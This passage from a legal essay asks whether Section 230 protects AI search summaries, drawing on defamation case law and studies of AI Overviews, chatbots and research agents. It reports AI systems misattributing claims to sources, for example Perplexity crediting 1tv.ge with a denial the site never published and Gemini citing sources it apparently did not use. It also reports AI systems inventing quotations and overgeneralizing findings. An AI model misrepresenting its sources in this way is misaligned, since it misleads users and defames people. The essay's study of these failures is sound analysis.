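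Under the Sixth Circuit's reading of Section 230, the origin of an accusation matters but endorsing it does not. This is far from the everyday view, in which someone who picks out an accusation, publishes it and adds an approving remark seems committed to it, and so looks like a principal in Goffman's sense.

Courts do not always separate what a person adds from what he reposts. Richard Brattin, a Missouri state senator, reposted a false claim that a handcuffed man was an illegal immigrant who had carried out the shooting at the Kansas City Chiefs' Super Bowl parade, and added a call for the president to close the border. In October 2025 a federal court refused him immunity, treating the whole repost as his own. Eric Goldman, a law professor, agrees in *A Massive Roundup of Section 230 Decisions* that the added words were Brattin's but argues that they were not themselves unlawful, even in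 context. Goldman has the better argument if *Jones* was correctly decided, because the false identification came from the original post.

### Requiring and buying unlawful material

The Ninth Circuit found a limit to this immunity in 2008. Roommates.com matched people with rooms to let and people looking for one. Before using the site, subscribers had to state their sex, their sexual orientation, whether they would bring children, and what they would accept in a roommate. The site supplied the possible answers and used subscribers' choices to decide which listings each person saw. Fair housing groups sued, alleging unlawful discrimination. They did not dispute that the site was an interactive computer service, so the argument was about who had provided the answers. Chief Judge Kozinski held that Roommates.com had helped to develop the answers by requiring subscribers to give them before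 they could use the site. The site kept its immunity for an open comments box in which subscribers could write whatever they liked.

Unlike Roommates.com, Matchmaker in *Carafano* had not asked anyone for unlawful answers. Kozinski also gave the example of a site that deletes the word "not" from a user's message that someone did not steal an artwork. The edit is tiny, but the resulting accusation is the site's own. Roommates.com lost its immunity but won the case in 2012, when the same court held that the fair housing laws do not cover the choice of a roommate.

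Accusearch sold confidential telephone records that it had bought from outside researchers. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, sued, and in 2009 the Tenth Circuit denied the company immunity. In McKeown's summary, the court did so because Accusearch had intentionally made illegal purchases of confidential information. It did not matter that the researchers had supplied the records, or whether Accusearch changed them, because the harm came from exposing private information and the company had paid people to obtain it.

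The Second Circuit reasoned similarly in August 2025 about EZ Lynk, which runs a kind of app store for customizing cars. Some of the apps disabled emissions controls. According to the complaint, EZ Lynk had worked with the makers of these apps before launching its system, and the judges inferred that it had recruited them. Goldman objects that the apps were still other people's content and that every app store works with developers to make sure their apps run.

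In these cases the companies were responsible because they had caused unlawful material to be created or put on the market. That poorly describes a service that summarizes existing pages, since it usually doesn't ask anyone to write anything.

### Criminal records without their endings

The closest precedent for machine summaries is the Fourth Circuit's *Tyrone Henderson, Sr. v. The Source for Public Data, L.P.* (2022), usually called *Public Data*. The company sold background information on people through PublicData.com. It asked for judgment at the start of the case, so Judge Richardson had to take the plaintiffs' allegations as true.

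According to those allegations, Public Data collected criminal, voting, driving and licensing records from public authorities, converted them into its own format and sold 50 million searches and reports a year. It replaced most of the detail in the criminal records, including how each case had ended, with its own brief summaries. When Robert McBride applied for a job, the employer used a report suggesting that every offence listed had led to a conviction, although prosecutors had dropped several of the charges. McBride did not get the job and sued under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which requires companies that prepare such reports to follow reasonable procedures for making them accurate.

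The trial court held that Section 230 barred the claims, and Richardson reversed. The records were allegedly accurate when they reached Public Data, and the company's omissions and summaries made them misleading. Richardson concluded that, on those facts, the company had helped to develop the misleading information. In *Zeran*, Wilkinson had included altering content among a publisher's protected functions, but Richardson took this to mean changes of format or procedure, not substance. He compared the company to someone who cuts letters out of a magazine to make a ransom note, and who is hardly acting as the magazine's editor.

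Goldman (2022), in *Fourth Circuit Takes a Wrecking Ball to Zeran and Section 230*, calls the opinion terrible and says it seems to overwrite core parts of *Zeran*. The opinion does narrow the word "alter" considerably. But if "alter" had no limit, Kozinski's hypothetical site could delete the "not" and blame the user for the accusation. Richardson's line between form and substance is also close to Berzon's in *Batzel*, because Cremers kept the email's basic message, whereas Public Data allegedly did not keep that of the court records.

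Public Data worked much like a summarizer. It took documents that other people had written, discarded most of the text and stated the rest briefly in its own words. It handled so many records that it probably didn't give each one individual attention. McBride's charges were real, but listing them without their outcomes gave the employer a false picture of him. Richardson did not require proof that the company had intended this. In a footnote he wrote that Section 230 protects services "only when they serve as a conduit for other's speech". He accepted that a conduit may edit that speech, but it can't change the substance in a way that makes it unlawful.

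The case is a limited guide. It concerned a statute about background reports, not defamation, and McBride still had to prove his allegations. Morrison Foerster's *Fourth Circuit Addresses Whether the CDA Bars Fair Credit Reporting Act Claims* notes that no federal appeals court had previously considered whether Section 230 bars such claims against background-report sites. The Fourth Circuit returned to a more protective approach in *M.P. v. Meta*, and Goldman's *Section 230 Still Works in the Fourth Circuit (For Now)* suggests that *Public Data* may turn out to be a "blip or edge case".

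Richardson let two of the four claims proceed on other grounds. One claim was that Public Data had failed to give people copies of their own records. He reasoned that such claims do not treat the company as a publisher, because they do not depend on anything improper in what it told third parties. According to Mass Law Blog's *Commonwealth v. Meta*, the highest court of Massachusetts adopted a similar limit in April 2026 in a case about features said to make Instagram addictive. This limit on Section 230 does little to help someone defamed by a summary, because a libel claim is always about the content.

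### The material contribution test

Richardson applied the material contribution test, which he took from several other appeals courts. Under this test, a service is responsible for developing unlawful information only if it goes beyond traditional editorial functions and materially contributes to what makes the information unlawful. The court applies the test to the particular statement at issue, not to the page as a whole. Richie therefore kept his immunity for the posts on TheDirty.com even though he added comments below them.

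Suppose a customer writes in a review, "The health inspector investigated this café for food poisoning and cleared it." A review site shortens this to "Health inspector investigated this café for food poisoning." If the shorter version is unlawful, it is because it suggests that the café may have poisoned people. The site created that suggestion by dropping "and cleared it", so it has materially contributed to the unlawfulness and loses its immunity. Now suppose the customer had falsely written, "This café poisoned forty people", and the site had turned this into the headline "Forty poisoned at café". The wording is new and the headline more prominent, but the customer made the false accusation, so the site would probably keep its immunity.

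To apply the test, a judge must therefore compare what the service received with what it published. The test also protects faithful summaries more than the old rule for publishers did.

### Adding to the content or to its illegality

The test's weak point is that the statute does not mention illegality. Courts disagree about whether a service develops information when it adds to the information's content or only when it adds to what makes that content unlawful.

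Judge Gould argued for the first reading in his dissent from the Ninth Circuit's refusal to rehear *Batzel v. Smith* (2003). In ordinary usage, he wrote, developing information means changing it, adding to it or presenting it in a new way. He thought Cremers had developed Smith's email by deleting the word "some" from its description of the art Batzel had supposedly inherited, laying it out as part of a newsletter and lending it his organization's credibility. The material contribution test would probably give the opposite result, because the email already accused Batzel of owning looted paintings, with or without the word "some".

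Gould's reading fits the words of the statute better, but it would take immunity away from almost anyone who selects or edits before publishing. He accepted this, and would have protected only those who screen or remove what others post. Berzon found the distinction unworkable because choosing some of the submitted messages is the same as rejecting the others. Gould replied that the two differ, because a moderator leaves up many messages that an editor would never have picked. He was right, but Cremers's deletion of the word "some" is still weak evidence that he had become the source of Smith's accusation.

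Courts that apply the material contribution test do not always keep to its wording. McKeown wrote in *Kimzey* that a site may lose immunity through a material contribution to "the creation or development of content". She left out the requirement that the site contribute to what makes the content unlawful, though she went on to ask whether the star rating had made the review more defamatory. Goldman, in *Ninth Circuit Criticizes Attempts to Plead Around Section 230*, complains of a "minor garbling of the legal standard" in the opinion.

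A looser version appeared in July 2025 in *Riganian v. LiveRamp*, a class action in a federal court in California. The plaintiffs alleged that LiveRamp had tracked them online and offline and compiled the data into "identity profiles" for sale. The court held that Section 230 does not protect a defendant that "contributes to or shapes the content at issue". It reasoned that LiveRamp was the profiles' information content provider because it was responsible at least in part for creating or developing them. Twelve days later a Texas appeals court used almost the same wording in a case about a republished news article. Goldman calls this "content shaping" exception illogical, and it could cover anything, since every editor shapes content.

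The court in *LiveRamp* could have reached the same result under the stricter test. The plaintiffs objected to LiveRamp building and selling detailed profiles of them, not to an error in somebody else's record, so on their account the compiling was itself part of the wrong. In *Kimzey*, by contrast, Yelp's system had added nothing to what Kimzey objected to.

The choice between the two readings matters most when a summary is accurate but the material it summarizes is false. If the summary introduces a falsehood, the company loses immunity on either reading. But if it correctly restates a libellous blog post in new words, the company has added to the content without adding to its illegality, so it could be sued on Gould's reading but would probably be protected on Richardson's. Richardson found that Public Data had developed its summaries, so he did not decide whether it had also "created"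 them. A person defamed by a rewritten blog post could therefore still argue that the company created the text of its summary, whether or not it added to the accusation.

The stricter reading can also make it harder to end weak lawsuits early, as Section 230 is supposed to do, because a judge must work out what was unlawful and where it came from before deciding whether a company contributed to the unlawfulness. This was easy in McBride's case because the court records showed how each charge had ended. A summary drawn from a dozen pages that contradict one another would be much harder to check.

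### A proposal to count ranking as content provision

The courts in these cases did not treat ordering other people's posts as development. Representatives Anna Eshoo and Tom Malinowski proposed to change this in 2020, and again in 2021, with the Protecting Americans from Dangerous Algorithms Act, which Congress did not pass. The bill would have treated a large platform as an information content provider if it used an algorithm to rank, promote or recommend material directly relevant to certain lawsuits over civil rights violations or international terrorism. It exempted simple, transparent methods, such as showing posts in chronological order.

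The bill would have applied to a platform that had not changed a word of the material. Under the material contribution test, ranking adds nothing to the illegality of a post inciting violence, because the post is equally unlawful anywhere on the page, though ranking may greatly increase the harm by bringing the post more readers. Eshoo and Malinowski dealt with this by limiting their rule to a few kinds of lawsuit instead of redefining development for all of them. According to the Mass Law Blog, the Third Circuit has since gone further in one respect, without new legislation, by treating TikTok's recommendations as the company's own speech. But a platform that ranks a libellous post first does not change its wording, whereas Public Data allegedly gave McBride's employer sentences that no court clerk had written.

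## What happens to a claim when a machine quotes, summarizes or combines its sources?

Public Data's summaries came from court records, whereas a generated answer may combine several web pages with what the model learned in training. Tracing a claim in that answer to its source requires examining how the system produces the answer.

### From a question to an answer with links

Most AI answers with links come from retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system fetches documents and then generates an answer from them. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) describes Google's overviews as close to this method. A custom version of Google's Gemini model works with the company's search ranking and its Knowledge Graph, a database of facts about people, places and things. The documents help constrain the model's answer. According to TechSpot, Google's own tests found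 that Gemini 3 hallucinates, or makes things up, 28% of the time without Google Search.

Companies publish few details, but the process generally begins with query rewriting, in which software turns what a person typed into one or more fuller searches. The system then searches an index, a stored copy of the web, for pages that share words with these searches or are close to them in meaning. A ranking program orders the pages by score. Next, the system cuts the highest-ranked pages into passages and copies some of them into the prompt, the text the model works from, along with the question and the company's instructions. Because the system copies only some passages, the prompt may include an accusation from the top of a page but not the denial at the bottom.

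The model generates the answer one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it assigns a probability to every token it knows, given the prompt and the answer so far, and the software picks one. For an answer made of the tokens t1, t2 and so on up to tn, the overall probability is the product

P(t1 | prompt) × P(t2 | prompt, t1) × … × P(tn | prompt, t1, …, tn−1)

where the vertical bar means "given". Nothing in this formula requires a sentence to follow from a passage. The passages make some continuations far more likely, but so do the model's training and the words it has already produced. An answer that has begun with "yes", for instance, is likelier to continue with reasons for a yes.

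Finally, the system attaches the links. Some systems have the model write citation markers as it generates the text, and others match finished sentences to pages. In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) raise the possibility that Google's overviews work the second way, though their data could not settle it. If they do, a link points to a page that may support the sentence but isn't necessarily where the sentence came from.

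No employee helps write a particular answer, but people at the company have made decisions that affect every step. They decide which topics get an overview. When Xu and colleagues ran 55,393 trending searches in March and April 2026, overviews appeared for 64.7% of those phrased as questions, but for only 7.5% of searches about politics. Google acknowledges limiting overviews on sensitive topics but does not publish its criteria. The company also decides how to pick pages for an overview. These are not always the top ordinary results, since nearly 30% of the websites cited did not appear on the first page of results for the same search. Engineers set the number of passages, the instructions about length and tone, and the temperature, which controls how random the choice of each token is.

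These decisions cover millions of answers at once, whereas West's editors wrote their headnotes one at a time. Even so, such decisions can favour a certain kind of claim. An instruction to open with a direct answer, for example, would make a bare "yes" more common. Outsiders also have some influence, since the person searching chooses the question and website owners can keep their pages out of the answers. At the time of the study, however, the controls for doing so also affected how the pages appeared in ordinary search.

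### Copied words and generated words

Extractive output consists only of passages copied word for word from sources. The search preview in *O'Kroley* and the results of Ross's legal search engine were both extractive. Somebody wrote every sentence an extractive system shows, though the system can still mislead by what it leaves out. Abstractive output states the content of sources in newly generated words, as an AI Overview does, and can include sentences that nobody has written before.

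Quotation marks don't reliably show that an AI system is quoting. A language model generates the words inside them the same way it generates any others, unless a separate program copies the quotation in. In *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, journalists found significant problems with the quotations in 12% of the 1,053 answers that contained any. The AI search service Perplexity, asked about a refuse collectors' strike in Birmingham, quoted a union leader as saying that members "cannot withstand drastic pay reductions of up to £8,000". In the BBC article it cited, she had said that they "can't afford to have savage pay cuts" of that size. The sentence would have been acceptable as a paraphrase, since the meaning is nearly the same, but presenting it as a quotation makes a false claim about which words she used.

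### An invented example

The two firms and three texts in this example are invented. Someone searches for "Is Tarnwick Press a scam?" and the system retrieves the following:

- Text A, from a local newspaper: "Tarnwick Press opened in 1998 and publishes books on local history."
- Text B, from a trade magazine: "Two authors accuse Tarnwick Publishing Services of charging for books it never printed. The company denies it."
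- Text C, a customer's review: "My book from Tarnwick Press came three weeks late."

A plain search engine ranks text B first of the three pages and shows only the names of the websites. An extractive system might quote the first sentence of text B, either alone or next to text C. An abstractive system working from text B alone might write: "Tarnwick Publishing Services denies two authors' accusation that it charged for books it never printed." Given all three texts, it might write: "Tarnwick Press, which opened in 1998, also trades as Tarnwick Publishing Services. Two authors accuse it of charging for books it never printed, and one customer's book came three weeks late."

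One can check such outputs with a simplified version of Xu and colleagues' method. They split each overview into single factual claims, replaced pronouns with the names they stood for, and looked for each claim in the cited pages. The resulting measure is the share of claims that the cited pages support.

| Output | Claims it states | Supported by | Share supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked links | None | – | – |
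| One quotation | Two authors accuse Tarnwick Publishing Services of charging for unprinted books | B | 1 of 1 (100%) |
| Two quotations side by side | Two authors accuse Tarnwick Publishing Services of charging for unprinted books | B | 2 of 2 (100%) |
| | A customer's book from Tarnwick Press came three weeks late | C | |
| Summary of text B | Two authors accuse Tarnwick Publishing Services of charging for unprinted books | B | 2 of 2 (100%) |
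| | Tarnwick Publishing Services denies it | B | |
| Combination of all three | Tarnwick Press opened in 1998 | A | 2 of 4 (50%) |
| | Tarnwick Press also trades as Tarnwick Publishing Services | None | |
| | Two authors accuse Tarnwick Press of charging for unprinted books | None | |
| | A customer's book from Tarnwick Press came three weeks late | C | |

The summary of text B has new wording but makes no new claim. The combination makes two novel claims, meaning claims that none of its sources makes. The first is that the two firms are the same. The second follows from it and applies the accusation against Tarnwick Publishing Services to Tarnwick Press. The Munich publisher complained of the same kind of error. The links and quotations may also lead a careless reader to confuse the firms, but they do not state that the firms are the same.

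Replacing the pronouns matters because the accusation in the combined answer, that "it" charged for books it never printed, repeats text B almost word for word. A checker that compared only wording would count that claim as supported and report 75% instead of 50%.

Even when the count is right, the share gives the opening date as much weight as the accusation of fraud, so adding four more correct facts about Tarnwick Press would raise the share to 75% without making the accusation any less harmful. The share also doesn't count omissions, so the single quotation scores 100% although it leaves out the firm's denial.

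### How novel claims arise

Many new claims come from leaving words out. If a summary of text B omits the two authors, it becomes "Tarnwick Publishing Services charged for books it never printed", which states their allegation as fact. Microsoft's Copilot did something similar when the Czech public broadcaster asked it what NATO does. It stated as fact that membership provides the best security guarantees in modern history. According to the EBU, the source was an interview with a politician, Alexandr Vondra.

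Dates and hedges disappear in the same way. When the BBC asked Copilot about bird flu, it reported that a vaccine trial was under way in Oxford, based on an article from 2006. In *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026) use "smoothing" for conclusions that are more decisive than the cited documents allow. In one of their examples, a report concluded that one method of generating images looked more promising than its main rival. The cited papers partly supported this, but one of them contained mixed results that the report's conclusion did not reflect.

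Leaving out the limits of a finding produces an overgeneralization. *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) describes a trial in which weekly doses of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. A summary by the model LLaMA 3.3 called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients, without mentioning the dose or the period. An AI system can also apply a figure to too large an area. In an example from the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), ChatGPT said there had been only seven cases of bird flu in "the UK and Europe", when seven was the figure for the UK alone.

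In other cases the system adds a connection. It may merge two things with similar names, as in the Tarnwick example. When asked about renaming the Gulf of Mexico, ChatGPT wrote that the Persian Gulf was to become the "American Gulf". The system may also add a cause. Copilot implied a causal link between Elon Musk's resignation as an adviser to Donald Trump and the public reaction to Musk's alleged Nazi salute. The EBU found no evidence for this link in the public record, and Copilot gave none.

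A yes-or-no question can lead an AI system to give an answer that none of its sources gave. When Georgia's public broadcaster asked Perplexity whether Musk had made a Nazi salute, Perplexity replied that the broadcaster's website, 1tv.ge, had no information about it, but then concluded that "according to 1tv.ge" he had not. The site had published no such denial, so Perplexity made a new claim and attributed it to the broadcaster.

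Training may be part of the explanation. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that the people who rate a model's answers during training prefer confident, widely applicable ones, so that the model learns to leave out qualifications. It also matters that the systems rarely decline to answer. In the EBU study, they refused only 17 of 3,113 questions.

### Faithful, supported and true

An answer is faithful to its sources if the texts the model worked from support every claim in it. A statement has citation support, a narrower property, if the linked page supports it. If the system cited text A for the sentence about the late book, the sentence would still be faithful, because text C supports it, but it would lack citation support.

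A faithful answer can be false because its sources are wrong or out of date. In 2025, the Canadian broadcaster CBC got an answer from Copilot stating that NATO had 30 members and that Sweden had not yet joined. The EBU notes that the answer accurately cited a CBC article from 2023, but by 2025 Sweden had joined and NATO had 32 members. Whether the answer was faithful depends on whether the article's date counts as part of what the article claimed. Deliberate falsehoods are harder to handle. In August 2026, the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested chatbots and search engines with false narratives spread by China, Iran and Russia. *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* (Huo, 2026) reports that the chatbots mostly debunked them, while the AI summaries above search results did worse. A system that only followed the pages it retrieved would repeat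 any false narratives they contained.

An unfaithful answer can also be true. Suppose a company register showed that Tarnwick Press and Tarnwick Publishing Services really were one business. The combined answer would be right about the firms, but the three texts would still support only half of its claims. The model might have learned of the connection in training, or it might have guessed correctly. TechSpot reports cases in which an accurate overview cites a page that contains inaccurate information.

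When deciding who made a claim, whether the system represented its source faithfully matters more than whether the claim is true, because an operator whose system repeats a source's false claim can at least point to the person who made it.

### How often summaries depart from their sources

The newest figures come from health questions. Between 16 and 18 September 2026, Agnoli and colleagues entered 3,611 questions from HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of realistic medical conversations, into Google, which showed an overview for 96.4% of them. A program called HallOumi then compared 12,175 statements with the pages cited for them and classified 47.1% as supported. Human checkers accepted more statements than HallOumi did, and correcting for this raises the estimate to 56.7%, with a range of 45% to 69%. About a fifth of all statements in the overviews made factual claims without a citation.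 One overview told a parent to keep a child awake after a bump to the head, an instruction that none of the cited pages gave.

Agnoli and colleagues also had a model grade the overviews against criteria written by physicians. They found practically no correlation (0.01) between these scores and the share of supported statements. Overviews that cited nothing scored about as well as the rest. The researchers offer three possible explanations but could not tell which was right: the pages may have been out of date or at odds with medical consensus, the model may have relied mainly on its training, or the system may have added the links afterwards. If either of the last two is right, the claims often did not come from the linked pages, and Google could hardly describe itself as a conduit for them.

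Singha Roy and colleagues tested newer models on a harder task, writing long research reports from many documents. They ran seven systems on questions from four collections and extracted each report's main conclusions. One AI agent looked for supporting evidence in the cited documents while another looked for evidence against. A model then scored each conclusion from 1 (no smoothing) to 5, and the researchers counted 3 or more as materially misleading. Depending on the collection, 23% to 32% of conclusions from the two versions of GPT 5.6 scored 3 or more, compared with 45% to 54% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 85% to 93% for Gemini Deep Research. Scores of 5, which include pure invention, were rare. A conclusion that goes too far is harder to attribute than an invented one, because part of it comes from the sources.

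Ordinary searches are a better test of AI Overviews. Of the 98,020 claims that Xu and colleagues checked in spring 2026, the cited pages did not support 11.0%. No cited page addressed 7.0% of the claims, a page contradicted 2.7%, and the pages conflicted on 1.4%. The true failure rate may be lower, because the researchers did not read cited social media posts. If those posts supported every unsupported claim in the overviews that cited them, the rate would fall to about 5.3%. The checker also wrongly marked some weather forecasts as unsupported because the cited pages had changed before the check.

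In the health category, Xu and colleagues found support for 94.8% of claims, far more than Agnoli and colleagues did, but the two studies used different questions and different tests of support. Xu and colleagues used trending searches, and only 74 of the health searches produced an overview. Agnoli and colleagues used HealthBench questions, which averaged 44 words. Xu and colleagues also accepted support from any page the overview cited, whereas Agnoli and colleagues looked for it in the pages cited for the particular statement. A system that draws on the right pages but often cites the wrong ones for particular statements would do well on the first test and badly on the second. No single percentage can therefore measure how often overviews make novel claims.

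Oumi, the AI start-up that developed HallOumi, tested how often Google's AI Overviews were accurate and how often the linked pages supported them. Search Engine Land reports that Oumi ran 4,326 searches based on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, in October 2025 and again in February 2026, after Google had moved from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3. The share of accurate overviews rose from 85% to 91%. But according to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*, the share of correct answers that the linked pages did not fully support also rose, from 37% to 56%. In February, about half of all answers (56% of 91%) were therefore correct but not fully supported by the pages they cited.

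In The Deep View's *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem* (2026), a Google spokesperson objected that Oumi had used one AI to grade another on an old benchmark full of errors, and that the questions did not reflect real searches. The objection to AI grading has some force. When Agnoli and colleagues checked 100 of HallOumi's verdicts by hand, they disagreed with 19, and in 16 of those they found support that HallOumi had missed. Missing such support would inflate both of Oumi's figures, so it does not by itself explain the rise. The Star's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?* (2026) includes a less reliable estimate that Google gives tens of millions of wrong answers an hour. It appears to apply the error rate to all of Google's searches, but Xu and colleagues saw an overview in only 13.7% of theirs.

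For the EBU study, 22 public broadcasters from 18 countries put 30 news questions to the free versions of ChatGPT (then running GPT-4o), Copilot, Gemini (2.5 Flash) and Perplexity in May and June 2025. Their journalists rated 2,709 answers and found at least one significant problem in 45% of them. Sourcing was the most common problem (31%), followed by accuracy (20%) and missing context (14%). Gemini did worst, with significant problems in 76% of its answers. In 54%, it made incorrect or unverifiable statements about its sources, such as crediting CBC News with claims while linking only to other organizations. The broadcasters had asked each assistant to use their own material where possible, and the EBU suspects that Gemini said it was doing so without actually using it, so the 54% may be higher than it would be for ordinary questions. The share of answers to the BBC's own questions that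 had significant problems fell from 51% in December 2024 to 37% in the 2025 test. Newer models have since replaced all the ones tested.

Peters and Chin-Yee studied the simplest task, summarizing one text at a time. They compared 4,900 summaries by ten models, from GPT-3.5 to ChatGPT-4.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with the original scientific abstracts and articles. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 overgeneralized in 26% to 73% of cases, depending on the model and the instructions, while the Claude models' summaries did not differ significantly from the originals. For 100 medical articles, the odds of a broad generalization were nearly five times as high in the machine summaries as in summaries by human experts. Telling a model to avoid inaccuracies roughly doubled the odds compared with a plain request for a summary.

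These rates depend on a strict definition. Peters and Chin-Yee count a change from past to present tense as a broader claim, so a summary that says coffee "does not" increase extra heartbeats overgeneralizes a trial's finding that "coffee did not increase" them. Many editors would let that pass. The results also show no steady trend across models. Most of the newer models in their study overgeneralized more than the older ones. Claude did best in that study, but the GPT models overstated less in the 2026 test of research reports. The first study used single texts and the second used large collections of documents, so the difference may come from the task rather than from changes in the models.

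## Can accurate pieces be put together into a new false claim?

In the Tarnwick example, the system that showed two genuine quotations side by side scored 100%, because the pages it quoted supported both. But showing only genuine pieces may not be enough to keep a system a conduit. Courts often rejected that argument from newspapers, long before search engines existed. Under the doctrine of defamation by implication, a publisher can be liable for a false and damaging meaning that readers take from individually true statements.

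### A shooting in Memphis

A classic example is the Tennessee Supreme Court's *Memphis Publishing Co. v. Nichols* (1978). In June 1971 the Memphis Press-Scimitar reported that a woman had arrived at Ruth Nichols's home, found her own husband there with Mrs. Nichols, and shot at him and then at Mrs. Nichols. The article left out that Mr. Nichols and two neighbours were also there, and that everyone had been sitting in the living room talking. Readers inferred an affair. Mrs. Nichols testified that she changed her telephone number four times because of harassing calls, including some from callers who said she had finally got caught.

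The newspaper's main defence was that every material fact in the article was true. Justice Brock answered that a publisher has to defend the meaning its words reasonably convey, and nobody claimed that the affair the article implied had happened. His test compares the article's effect on a reader with the effect the full facts would have had. No reader who knew about the husband and the neighbours would have suspected adultery.

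The article was slightly less accurate than the newspaper suggested. It said the shooting happened on "Thursday night", but both police reports put it in the middle of the afternoon, and a night-time visit looks more like an affair. Brock therefore stated a slightly broader principle than the facts required.

The reporter had worked from police records, where one report mentioned the other people in the house and another did not. The parties disputed whether he could have seen both. If he had only the shorter report, he did not leave anything out on purpose. Brock did not require proof that the omission was deliberate. For a private person such as Mrs. Nichols, it was enough that the newspaper had failed to take reasonable care. A summarizer that receives only some passages of a page is in a similar position to a reporter with only the shorter report, because the omission happens before it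 starts writing.

### Whether the arranger must intend the implication

Other courts require more because almost any true report can suggest something unpleasant to somebody. The D.C. Circuit's *Luis Jaime Castillo Butters v. National Academy of Sciences and Marcia McNutt* (2026) concerned a Peruvian archaeologist who lost his membership of the academy after a former student accused him of sexual harassment. A news site covering his removal quoted McNutt, the academy's president, as saying that members need to be role models in their professional conduct. Castillo argued that her comment implied he was a harasser.

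Judge Ginsburg rejected this claim. In his court, a speaker is liable for a damaging inference from true facts only if the wording or presentation also gives positive evidence that the speaker "intends or endorses" the inference, such as a suggestive juxtaposition or an inflammatory headline. McNutt's remark contained no such evidence. Any damaging inference came from the rest of the article, for which she was not responsible. By the same reasoning, people whose pages are quoted in a search summary are not responsible for what the summary implies by combining them.

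Ginsburg contrasted this with the case of Kendall Fells, a union official who had resigned for reasons unrelated to sexual misconduct. The union described his departure as the culmination of an investigation that had uncovered abusive behaviour towards "predominantly female staff". The D.C. Court of Appeals let Fells sue because the union's wording linked him to an investigation that had led to another official's departure days earlier.

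New York's highest court had left the choice of test open for nearly two decades when a lower appeals court, the Appellate Division, First Department, took it up in *Stepanov v Dow Jones & Co., Inc* (2014). According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, Maxim Stepanov wanted a test that did not require intent or endorsement. He lost, and the court adopted a rule close to Washington's. California's rule is easier on plaintiffs. A publisher there who puts true facts side by side so as to imply a defamatory connection may be responsible for it if the audience could reasonably understand the publication that way. In one California case, a broadcast linked an antique dealer to a convicted felon and added that the dealer was reportedly out of town during a criminal investigation and would not disclose where he had got a candelabra. The court held that viewers could infer that the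 dealer sold stolen goods.

A case about a political advertisement has sharpened the disagreement. Roy Moore, a former chief justice of Alabama, ran for the US Senate in 2017 amid reports that he had pursued teenage girls decades earlier. Senate Majority PAC, a group supporting his opponent, ran an advertisement against him. One frame quoted a blogger's claim that a shopping mall had banned Moore "for soliciting sex from young girls". The next frame read, "One he approached 'was 14 and working as Santa's helper.'" The second quotation came from coverage of Wendy Miller, who had said that when she was 14 Moore told her she looked pretty, and that when she was 16 he asked her out. Moore's lawyer, Wittenbrink (2026), points out in *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* that no earlier report had accused Moore of asking Miller for sex.

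A jury awarded Moore $8.2 million in 2022. In April 2026 the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, overturned the verdict, as Courthouse News reported. Because Moore was a public figure, he had to prove "actual malice", meaning that the group knew the accusation was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. The court also required proof that the group had meant to convey the accusation, or had run the advertisement knowing that viewers would probably hear it. This extra proof is required because, as Virginia Defamation Lawyer's *Proving Malice in Defamation by Implication Cases* explains, someone who makes a statement with both a harmless and a harmful meaning may have intended only the harmless one. The judges thought the advertisement was "a negligent error at best".

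Wittenbrink asked the Supreme Court in July 2026 to hear the case. He argues that a publisher who knows its sources and deliberately builds a false message from them already knows that the message is false. In a supporting brief, the advocacy group Eagle Forum ELDF (2026) objects that defendants could escape liability by testifying that they did not intend the spliced meaning. The objection has some merit here because the jury disbelieved the defendant's witnesses, but the appeals court held that this alone was not enough.

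The group also added words of its own to the quotations in the advertisement. It wrote "One he approached," where "one" refers back to the "young girls" of the previous frame. That phrase combined two separate stories into an accusation about Miller.

Both courts speak of intent, but Ginsburg looked for it in the text, which a judge can also do with a machine-written summary. The Eleventh Circuit asked what the people behind the advertisement meant. A plaintiff could seldom prove that anyone at a search company meant a summary's implication, because nobody there normally reads the summary before it appears.

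### Repeating someone else's accusation

A company can also argue that its summary only reports what other people allege. The common law answers this with the repetition rule, an old rule that made a newspaper liable for a reader's libellous letter as if the newspaper had written it. In the English case *Lewis v Daily Telegraph* (1964), Lord Devlin explained that a publisher who adds "it is rumoured that" must still prove that the rumour was true, not just that it existed.

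Ginsburg relied on a related distinction in the other half of Castillo's case. The sentence "I think Jones lied" can be false in two ways, if the speaker doesn't think so or if Jones didn't lie. The academy had announced that it was removing Castillo for violating its code of conduct. He did not dispute that this was its reason, but he denied violating the code, so the court revived his ordinary defamation claim. A summary stating that two authors accuse Tarnwick Publishing Services of charging for unprinted books can be false in the same two ways, and under the repetition rule, the fact that the authors made the accusation is not a sufficient defense.

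However, Virginia Defamation Lawyer's *Reporting on Allegations Doesn’t Necessarily Imply They’re True* describes a 2025 Virginia ruling that merely mentioning allegations does not imply that they are correct. The fair report privilege also protects an accurate account, or a fair abridgement, of official proceedings such as a trial, so a journalist can report a witness's accusation without having to prove it. An account that gives the charge but leaves out the acquittal is not fair, so the privilege would not cover reports like the one Public Data allegedly sold about McBride.

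The exception for neutral reportage comes from *Edwards v. National Audubon Society* (1977). The New York Times had reported the society's charge that scientists who defended the pesticide DDT were being paid to lie. The Second Circuit held that the Constitution protects accurate and disinterested reporting of serious charges that a responsible, prominent organization makes against public figures. Other American courts have been reluctant to follow the decision, and Pennsylvania's highest court rejected the privilege in 2004. English law has a comparable defence for accurate and impartial accounts of a dispute on a matter of public interest. Neither American exception would normally cover a summary of anonymous complaints about a small bookshop, because they involve no official proceeding, prominent accuser or public figure.

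Under the repetition rule, even someone who accurately repeats another person's claim can be liable for it. In the United States, Section 230 protects online services from this rule, so authorship matters mostly because a service can lose that protection if it counts as the claim's author.

### Altered quotations and paraphrases

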